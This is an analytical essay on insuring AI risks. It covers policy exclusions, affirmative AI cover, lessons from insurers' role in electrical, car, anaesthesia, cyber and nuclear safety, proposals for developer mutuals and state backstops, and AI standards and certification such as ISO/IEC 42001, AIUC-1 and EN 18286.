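Many insurers have sought permission to exclude AI risks, but it is unclear how many customers have lost cover. Insurers generally need state regulators' approval to change standard policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and The Information reported in April that states had approved over 80% of requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most, and that some exclusions took effect as early as January. AIG filed for an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use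 it. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in August thought the filings would lead to wider use. CSIS says that no institution has a national picture of what businesses can insure.

One statistic in the CSIS paper makes the insurance coverage gap look bigger than it is. A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy that covers a given loss. A discrimination claim over a hiring tool, for example, may be covered by employment insurance even though the other seven types exclude it.

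### Policies that name AI

*Affirmative coverage* is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. One of the oldest products is Munich Re's aiSure, on the market since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a target for a model's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse. Evaluation is part of the product, because setting the target and deciding when to pay both require measuring the model's performance.

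Newer policies cover a wider range of failures. Armilla, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, offers up to $25 million per customer and covers errors such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires customers to be certified against its own standard, AIUC-1. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

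Premiums are harder to find than limits because insurers rarely publish what individual customers pay. Trout and colleagues describe current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that included generative AI. This is weak evidence of demand, because respondents didn't have to buy anything and insurers may charge far more than an extra 10%.

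Advertised cover may also differ from what an insurer pays. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each pair, three people judged whether public documents showed that the insurer covered the threat, excluded it or left the matter unclear. Leung and colleagues found insurers specialising in threats such as hallucinations, falling model performance or deepfakes. But they counted a threat as covered if an insurer said so on a marketing page, so they regard their results as an upper limit on the cover that exists.

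Frontier developers' possible losses are far larger than the available policies would cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered *captives*, insurers that a business owns to cover itself. A captive can set money aside, but unless it passes risk on to outside insurers, nobody new has a financial reason to examine the developer's safety work. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and pool safety research. Dattani also works for AIUC.

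### The eight-part plan

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes eight pieces of shared infrastructure for AI insurance:

1. **Incident data:** insurers pool records of claims and near misses in a common format.
2. **Accumulation research:** insurers study how one failure could hit many customers at once, since three companies supply over 80% of the market for models that businesses use.
3. **Standards:** insurers help write detailed requirements for AI agents and reward customers who meet them.
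4. **Contracts:** industry bodies publish consistent definitions, and regulators set a date for ending silent coverage.
5. **Risk selection:** underwriters use audits and regular technical tests as well as questionnaires.
6. **Pricing:** insurers base premiums on test results, safeguards and actual use of AI.
7. **Monitoring:** insurers keep checking systems and help customers fix faults.
8. **Incident response and claims:** specialists contain the damage, find the cause and pass the lessons on to underwriters and standards bodies.

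The parts depend on each other, so it is hard to know where to begin. Many are also public goods, so insurers have as little incentive to pay for them as AI developers have to pay for safety research. An insurer with unusually good claims data, for example, would rather keep it private and use it to undercut its rivals.

Trout and colleagues answer that the data won't stay valuable for long. They say the length of tasks agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start. Claims can take a year or more to reach an insurer's pricing models, and by then many customers will be running different systems.

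AIUC estimates that recorded incidents with frontier AI grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, and an insurer still using the 2023 rate would have overestimated the frequency of incidents fivefold. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they also think that the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

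Evaluations can partly replace claims data because they measure the customer's current system. Two retailers may use the same model but very different safeguards, and an industry average would not show the difference. Data on the severity of losses should stay useful for longer than data on their frequency, since a leak of bank details costs much the same whether an AI agent or an employee causes it.

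But evaluations are much better at measuring common failures than rare disasters. Suppose the refund agent passes all ten thousand tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If it handles a million requests a year, it could fail 300 times. Showing with the same confidence that it will fail less than once a year would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real requests. An insurer can't use a test like this to establish that a $10 million loss has a 2% chance of happening each year. Red teaming may find a way for such a loss to happen, but not finding one doesn't show that none exists.

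No one has yet established which test scores best predict claims. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn this during the early, labour-intensive years. Evaluations are probably good enough now to justify moderate discounts for better controls, but insurers can't yet use them to calculate precisely how much capital to hold against a disaster.

### Are the warnings overblown?

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. The new policies from CFC, AIUC and others give their view some support, although coverage limits are still low.

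Marsh's executives also doubt that AI needs separate treatment. Nick Studer, who runs its risk business, said that many AI risks are versions of existing ones, and he wasn't sure that any were entirely new to insurers. He also said it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh sells policies on behalf of insurers, so it benefits when those policies are broad and easy to explain. But the point about causes is a good one, because if an employee approves a bad refund that an AI agent recommended, it is hard to say whether the loss arose from AI.

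The largest economic claims deserve the most doubt. AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of American economic output over ten years depends on what insurers do. It started with the International Monetary Fund's forecast of AI's benefits and adjusted an index of how ready the country is for AI. AIUC chose the size of the adjustment it attributed to insurance, so the estimate mostly reflects that assumption.

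Businesses can't go without insurance where a contract or law requires it. But plenty of companies run uninsured risks, and some probably don't realise they are doing so with AI. CSIS's claim that for many businesses, an activity without insurance is "effectively prohibited" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

### What exclusions might lead to

Exclusions could increase demand for assurance. If the retailer's usual insurer excludes AI but its bank requires proof of insurance, the retailer has to buy the missing cover from a specialist, who can demand an audit first. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re expects exclusions to create this kind of "repurchase demand", according to Trout and colleagues. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company and an early customer for specialist AI cover, became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. It accepted regular testing in exchange for cover, but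 this doesn't show that an exclusion led it to do so.

Exclusions could also leave victims unpaid and insurers with no role in checking AI systems. Suppose nobody asks the retailer for proof of insurance and the whole business is worth $2 million. A 2% annual chance of losing it costs the owners an average of $40,000 a year, so they won't pay $280,000 for insurance. After a $10 million accident, the victims would have at most $2 million to share. An insurer that had excluded AI would owe nothing and would have no reason to ask how the agent worked. Under silent coverage, the victims might at least have received something, perhaps after a long dispute.

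Large businesses with demanding customers have good reason to buy the cover back and probably will, while many small ones will probably go without. The exclusions are too new to show how many businesses will do each. A legal requirement to carry AI insurance would bring in more small companies, but only if insurers offered policies those companies could afford.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should reward good practice instead of excluding AI from coverage, and points to guidance such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Underwriters can use such guidance to decide what questions to ask, but someone still has to verify the answers.

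### The CSIS proposals

CSIS wants governments to turn the withdrawal of cover into a market that rewards safety. It makes four proposals:

1. **An incident database at NIST.** Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some legal protection. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. **A working group of state and federal officials.** It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
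3. **A federal backstop for catastrophic losses.** The government would pay only after private insurers and the AI industry had paid their shares, and Congress would wait for better data before activating it.
4. **Licensed independent verification organisations.** These would check AI systems against measurable standards, and insurers could use the results.

The deadline in the second proposal is probably the easiest to justify. Insurers already know what their policies say, and customers who learn they aren't covered can look for cover before an accident. Starting in 2019, Lloyd's similarly told its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. CSIS credits this kind of clarity with creating a real cyber insurance market, although it also says that separate cyber policies were already a mainstream product by the late 2010s.

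Even Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who doubt that insurers make good regulators, support the database. But incident counts alone don't give insurers a failure rate, and the counts would soon be out of date. The database would be more useful for learning how agents fail and what the failures cost.

The verification proposal would provide the most money for assurance. Connecticut plans to license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and their findings will carry defined weight in lawsuits. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS paper that favours it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks once did with credit rating agencies.

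Legal protection for verified systems could also weaken demand for insurance. Under an Ohio bill that was still in committee in August 2026, courts would presume that the owner of a verified system was not liable for the harms that the verification covered. Victims could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a known risk. The bill would give companies a strong reason to pay for verification, but less reason to buy liability insurance or to prevent harms that the verifier had missed. Connecticut's approach is safer in this respect because it lets a court consider the verification as evidence without presuming that the company is not liable.

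## Whether insurers have made other industries safer

Supporters of AI insurance often point to industries that became safer with insurers' help. American insurers helped create test laboratories for electrical goods and crash tests for cars, and they opened their files to researchers studying accidents in anaesthesia. Accidents or deaths fell in all three fields. Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and its record is much less impressive. In each case it is hard to tell what would have happened without the insurers.

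### Electricity, cars and anaesthesia

In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because electrical equipment was causing fires they had to pay for. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified the ones that passed. No law required the UL mark, but according to Trout and colleagues, insurers and retailers came to expect it, and electrical codes later required some products to be certified by UL or a similar body.

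One example is a device that cuts the power when it detects a dangerous electrical arc. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996. The national electrical code required the device from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%.

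This shows how a private standard can become a public rule, but it is weak evidence of what insurers achieved, because wiring and appliances changed in many other ways over those 23 years. Insurers no longer fund UL, so their main contribution may have been to start an organisation that continued without their funding.

After the Second World War, car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout and colleagues write that this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute didn't exist for the first half of the century, and roads, seat belts and emergency medicine improved too. The ratings probably saved lives, since they let buyers compare cars on the same test, but we can't tell how many from the 90% figure.

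The evidence on insurers monitoring their customers is better. Jin and Vasserman (2021), whom Trout cites, studied American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored. The result covers only volunteers, but it separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of safer drivers to volunteer.

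Anaesthesia is the best documented favourable case. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington started the Closed Claims Project in 1984, after a steep rise in malpractice premiums. Insurers opened their files on finished claims, and anaesthetists read them to reconstruct how each injury happened. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) explains the reasoning, which was that premiums should fall if doctors injured fewer patients.

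In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers of the files judged that two monitors used together, one measuring oxygen in the blood and the other carbon dioxide in the breath, could have prevented 93% of the preventable accidents. The accidents that better monitoring could have prevented had cost 11 times as much in payouts as the rest, so insurers had good reason to care. By 1990, some insurers were offering discounts to anaesthetists who used both monitors and followed the society's standards, according to *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990).

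Trout and colleagues put the discounts at 15–25%. They report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Drugs, equipment and training were also improving, so the project can't explain the whole tenfold fall. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which can make an accident look easier to prevent than it was. Doctors ran the project, and insurers supplied the files and the discounts.

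Still, in anaesthesia we can trace each step from the insurance claims to the cause, the remedy and the discount, which we can't do for cars or electrical fires. A similar process could work for AI, but it would have to be faster, because data from claims involving AI agents goes out of date much sooner than data from anaesthesia claims.

### What cyber insurance changed

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe the hope at the time that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers were also expected to keep up with hackers better than lawmakers could, because they rewrote their policies every year. Supporters of AI insurance now make much the same case.

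Insured companies report that insurance affects their security. *Most Companies Improve Cybersecurity to Benefit Insurance Coverage* (Tuttle, 2024) describes a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security firm Sophos. Of the companies with a cyber policy, 97% had invested in their defences to help with insurance. More than three-quarters of respondents said this had enabled them to get cover, and 67% said it had got them a better price. But Sophos sells such defences, and the survey can't show what these companies would have spent without insurance or whether they suffered fewer breaches.

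Other research is less encouraging. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, which models companies' choices mathematically, finds that insurance usually leads a company to do less to prevent a breach and more to limit the damage afterwards. Talesh and Cunningham (2021), whom Trout cites, found that cyber insurers' growing use of data and technology had little practical effect on the insurers' behaviour.

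Part of the problem is that insurers often rely on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers learn so little from the answers, Schwarcz and Wolff write, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security therefore pays the same as before. An insurer that insisted on a technical inspection could lose the customer to a rival with a shorter questionnaire.

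Claims for ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment) jumped in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

Insurers also became stricter. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual devices for attacks. They have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers. In 2021, major insurers formed CyberAcuView, a partnership to pool their data.

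This is the best evidence that cyber insurers can make companies improve their security, but insurers didn't try until heavy losses forced them to. Trout and colleagues think that earlier minimum requirements would have lessened the surge in ransomware, and that insurers delayed because they were competing for customers. It is also unclear how much the new requirements reduced attacks, because criminals changed their methods and companies that had watched competitors pay ransoms had their own reasons to improve.

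Even basic facts about this market are uncertain. Companies in the Sophos survey said that insurers typically paid 63% of the cost of an incident, while Trout and colleagues cite 28% for the average breach. The figures may count different losses, but a gap this large suggests that the data are poor.

### How lawyers kept the lessons private

Insurers could have learned more from breaches if they had seen what investigators found. Early cyber policies mainly paid for lawsuits over stolen personal data, so insurers wanted lawyers involved from the start. Many of these lawyers call themselves "breach coaches", as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) explain in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*. They coordinate the whole response to a breach, including the technical investigation. American law can keep an investigator's work out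 of court if it helps a lawyer advise a client or prepare for a lawsuit, so companies have a reason to let the lawyer hire the investigator.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted their contact with the client. Law firms increasingly asked for no final report, and lawyers frequently refused to give insurers anything in writing, so an insurer might pay for a breach without learning which defence had failed.

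After thieves took the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. Lawyers responded by limiting written reports even further, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

The interviews explain why insurers learned less from two decades of claims than one might expect, though they can't show how many later breaches a frank report would have prevented. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation whether or not a lawyer runs it. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence about the attack. This approach would also suit AI incidents, since developers too have legal reasons to avoid candid reports.

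### The dispute over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that regulators' pay doesn't depend on their performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a factory's risk. It can also inspect the factory, charge more for bad practice, refuse cover, pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

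An insurer's conditions can be hard to avoid. Logue (2015) notes in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* that most people can't buy a home without a mortgage or get a mortgage without home insurance.

Insurers have reasons to want fewer accidents, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid on every claim that doesn't happen. Lower risks also let it cut prices and win customers.

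Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this view credits insurers with reducing a problem that insurance creates. People have less reason to be careful when someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call *moral hazard*. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do about safety only limits this effect, and that it would count as regulation only if it made customers safer than they would be without insurance.

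The refund agent shows the difference. As before, controls costing $50,000 a year halve its 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the retailer's gain from the controls depends on who bears the loss:

| The retailer's position | Yearly gain from the controls | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
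| Insured at a fixed premium, but pays the first $1 million of a loss | $10,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a premium that follows the risk | $100,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured and worth only $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| Worth $2 million, but legally required to buy full cover at a premium that follows the risk | $100,000 | Yes |

For a retailer that could pay for the accident itself, a well-priced policy only restores the incentive it had before it bought insurance, as Abraham and Schwarcz would expect. For the retailer worth $2 million, insurance creates a stronger incentive than it had before. Trout argues more generally that insurance can reduce harm overall only where something already makes companies too careless, such as an inability to pay, overconfidence or a race for customers. Even then, the insurer has to check them.

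Insurers often have little reason to do that work, because others share the benefit. Suppose research into hidden instructions would cost $10 million and prevent $40 million in claims across the whole market. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $4 million, so it wouldn't pay for the research alone. If ten such insurers split the cost, each would pay $1 million and save $4 million, but each would do better by letting the other nine pay. Competition makes this free-rider problem worse, because rivals can cut their prices at the next renewal and force the insurer to pass on its savings.

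Insurers got around this problem by jointly funding Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Cyber insurers, by contrast, mostly kept their data to themselves until they suffered losses from ransomware.

Liability insurers can also save money by making it harder for victims to win in court, which can be cheaper than preventing harm, as the breach coaches show. Trout also notes that an insurer that gives serious safety advice may be sued if the advice is bad, which is a reason to give less of it.

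In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) accept that each insurer wants its own customers to be safer in the short term, but argue that insurers as a group need risk to continue and that some have tried to slow the arrival of self-driving cars. Their general claim is hard to reconcile with car insurers' campaign for airbags. A simpler explanation for insurers' weak safety efforts is that stronger ones would cost money and annoy customers.

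The evidence from cyber insurance suggests that Abraham and Schwarcz are mostly right about how insurers behave when they compete separately. Ben-Shahar and Logue's view fits better where insurers share the cost of research, can see what customers are doing, and have a remedy they can reward customers for using. AI insurers could meet those conditions for everyday failures such as bad refunds, but probably not for catastrophes.

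### Why an AI catastrophe is harder to insure

An insurer relies on most of its customers not having an accident in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and the chance of more than twenty in a year is less than 1 in 500. If it charges 40% more than its expected losses, it collects $140 million in premiums and usually makes a profit.

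Now suppose that all 1,000 retailers use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that hits all of them at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the losses come in a single bill for $10 billion, or about 70 years of premiums.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows devices, a mild example of one failure causing losses for many policyholders at once. Cybersecurity Dive reported expected insured losses of $1 billion, compared with direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies. The market for AI models is concentrated, like the market for security software.

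Insurers also have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from, though this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Early nuclear insurers also had very little data, but they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which Trout says was roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one every 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, and insurers knew broadly which dangers to expect. Trout concedes that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

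The last difficulty is that an AI catastrophe could be too large to insure. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or two million.

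The essay suggests punitive damages as a remedy. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could make the developer pay for the larger risk while it still has money. This works only if a small accident happens first and the court can judge how close it came to being a catastrophe.

### Nuclear power and terrorism

American electricity companies refused to build nuclear plants until insurance limited what an accident could cost them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has since amended, three layers of money now stand behind a nuclear accident:

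1. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million.
2. All the plant operators together cover about $13 billion more, which they pay only after an accident.
3. The government is responsible for losses above that. The Act caps what the industry owes, so Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with bringing in private insurers and giving utilities enough cover to invest. The government has made a modest profit on it so far. This shows that a backstop can help an industry grow, but it doesn't show whether the scheme made the industry safer.

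The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is evidence against the claim that insurers make industries safer. The plant's operator already had liability insurance, and since 1975 the law had also made operators share the cost of each other's worst accidents. Neither arrangement had led operators to police each other effectively. After the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. A mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders, requires INPO membership and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

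Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Insurers may well deserve some of the credit, because the inspections affect what operators pay for insurance. But operators had also just seen one accident turn the public against the whole industry, and a federal regulator could shut them down. INPO itself relied on that power, and once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

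The market for terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which caused $32.5 billion in losses. Insurers had been covering terrorism without charging properly for it, and they quickly excluded it or left the market. Many bank loans required the cover, so major building projects stalled and airlines could not fly. In response, a 2002 law created a federal programme to share future losses with insurers.

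The programme brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An AI backstop could create more, because an AI developer makes many of the decisions that determine how dangerous its models are, while the owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists.

### A developers' mutual or a state backstop

Like Dattani, Trout wants frontier developers to form a mutual. Each would pay premiums based on its risk and how much its models do, and the mutual would inspect its members and fund shared research. Trout would accept a law that made developers insure against catastrophes and barred them from using captives instead. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to cover them through a joint company, probably at a higher price.

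A mutual would ease the free-rider problem, because its members would share both the cost of research and the savings. But it would do little to spread the risk. If five developers split a $20 billion claim equally, each would still owe $4 billion. Trout admits that pooling doesn't work well for losses this large, and values the mutual mainly because its members would have a reason to watch each other.

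The nuclear industry's mutual insurer is a weaker precedent for an AI mutual than it seems. Nuclear operators formed theirs largely to cover damage to their own plants, while the worst AI accidents might hurt mostly people outside the AI companies. Members of an industry can also protect its reputation by hiding problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details began to come out, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement. An AI mutual would therefore need a duty to share its findings with a regulator.

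Even a mutual could not pay for the largest catastrophes, so Trout and colleagues also propose a state backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. One objection is that developers will take less care if taxpayers cover the worst losses.

How much a state promise to cover extreme losses weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions depends on how much the developer could have paid itself. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of harm and could halve that chance for $300 million a year. If it could pay for all the harm, the precaution would save it an expected $1 billion a year, so it would spend the money. If the state promised to pay everything above $20 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $100 million a year, so it would not spend the money. A developer worth only $20 billion would have that weaker incentive even without the promise.

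Governments may also rescue a company without having promised to. Trout worries that AI firms could become too important to fail, though a brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that government help was limited in that case. If developers already expect a rescue, a formal backstop does less to weaken their incentive to prevent accidents, and it lets the government ask for something in return.

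The state could charge the developer a fee equal to the state's share of the expected loss. In the example, that share is $1.8 billion a year at a 1% risk and $900 million at a 0.5% risk, so the fee would restore the developer's full $1 billion incentive to invest in safety. A flat fee would raise money but leave the incentive unchanged. To set a fee that varies with the risk, officials would have to distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.5% chance, which nobody can yet do.

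Trout and colleagues also suggest making security and transparency requirements a condition of the backstop, and giving insurers summary scores from the government's classified tests of AI models. The government could set such conditions without knowing a precise probability, so they are probably more practical than a perfectly priced fee. But it would then be doing much of the regulating itself.

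## Standards and certificates for AI systems

Few banks or insurers have engineers who can judge whether a retailer's AI refund agent is safe. A certificate lets them all rely on one check, which the retailer pays for. Certificates also expire, so the retailer has to keep paying for checks even when public concern about AI is low. Whether this spending improves safety depends on what the certifier checks.

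### From the drafting committee to the certificate

A committee of experts debates a draft standard until enough of them accept it. Their employers mostly pay for their time, so a large AI company can send several people to meetings where a charity struggles to send one. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

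Standards bodies recover some of their costs by selling their standards. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers must do to competently certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. National accreditors use rules like these to decide which certifiers to recognise. BSI (2026), a British company that sells standards and certification, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies.

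The retailer then hires a certifier. Auditors read the retailer's documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether staff do what the documents describe. If the retailer passes, its certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, got its certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

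| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Committee of experts | Mostly the experts' employers |
| Publication | Standards body | Its members and people who buy the text; in Europe, partly the Commission |
| Accreditation | National accreditor | The certifier |
| Assessment and certificate | Certifier | The retailer |
| Yearly surveillance | Certifier | The retailer |

Certifiers usually quote a price for each job, based mainly on how many days their auditors will need. Under long-standing accreditation rules, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first assessment, and a renewal about two-thirds. Suppose the retailer's first assessment takes 12 days at $2,000 a day. The retailer pays $24,000 at the start, $8,000 in each of the next two years, and $16,000 for the renewal. After the first assessment, the certifier earns $32,000 every three years. The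 time the retailer's staff spend on paperwork may well cost more than the audits.

### Certifying the company or testing the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. An auditor checks whether the retailer has put someone in charge of AI, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The standard doesn't set a maximum number of bad refunds. In principle, the retailer could hold a certificate while its agent mishandles one request in fifty, as long as it measured the problem and followed its own procedure for responding to it.

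A certificate can be narrow in scope. The one that the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) received in April covers the company's use of AI in developing software, consulting and internal work, and states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". A customer would be wrong to take it as proof that a particular product is safe.

AIUC-1, the standard from the AI insurance company AIUC, is closer to what Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. It applies to a particular AI agent and covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard, says certification requires quarterly red teaming and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. Other organizations can also certify agents, such as BSI, whose *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*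 likewise combines attacks on the agent with an audit.

Even so, a company can meet some AIUC-1 requirements with documents alone, especially where harm is a matter of judgement. So a bank that asks the retailer for its certificate should also ask for the latest quarterly test results and check that they cover the version of the agent the retailer now uses.

The European standards for the AI Act mix the two approaches. The only one the Commission has approved so far, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems. It follows Article 17 of the Act closely, and BSI (2026) points out that neither ISO 9001, the general quality standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001 matches that article as written. For example, neither covers the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. The certifier DQS also warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself confer compliance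 with the Act. The remaining drafts deal more directly with AI systems. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists drafts on logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | European standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | One agent's safeguards and behaviour in tests, plus company controls | Quality management now; technical requirements in draft |
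| Who checks | A certifier, preferably an accredited one | An auditor and testers | Often the provider itself; an outside body in some cases |
| How often | Yearly, with renewal every three years | Tests every quarter, audit every year | The provider must keep complying; outside certificates last up to four or five years |
| Main costs | Auditor days and staff time | The same, plus repeated testing | Staff time, plus fees where the Act requires an outside body |

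The "who checks" row matters a great deal for funding because the European standards could make thousands of companies spend more on compliance without giving independent assessors much work. The AI Act lets companies that sell software for hiring or credit scoring assess their own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval.

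### The European timetable

A company that follows a European standard can benefit from a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators start by assuming that the company meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission itself checks whether AI standards are suitable, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains.

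In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes how the hundreds of experts involved had been arguing about working methods and who could take part.

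In October 2025 the two bodies decided to take shortcuts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would finish six delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if its consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version. This is defensible when companies need something to follow, but known objections may go unanswered in the first edition.

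CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated for a document about quality management. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month.

The EU has also given companies more time. In July 2026 it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which put the Commission's proposed delay into law. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and the rest on 2 August 2028.

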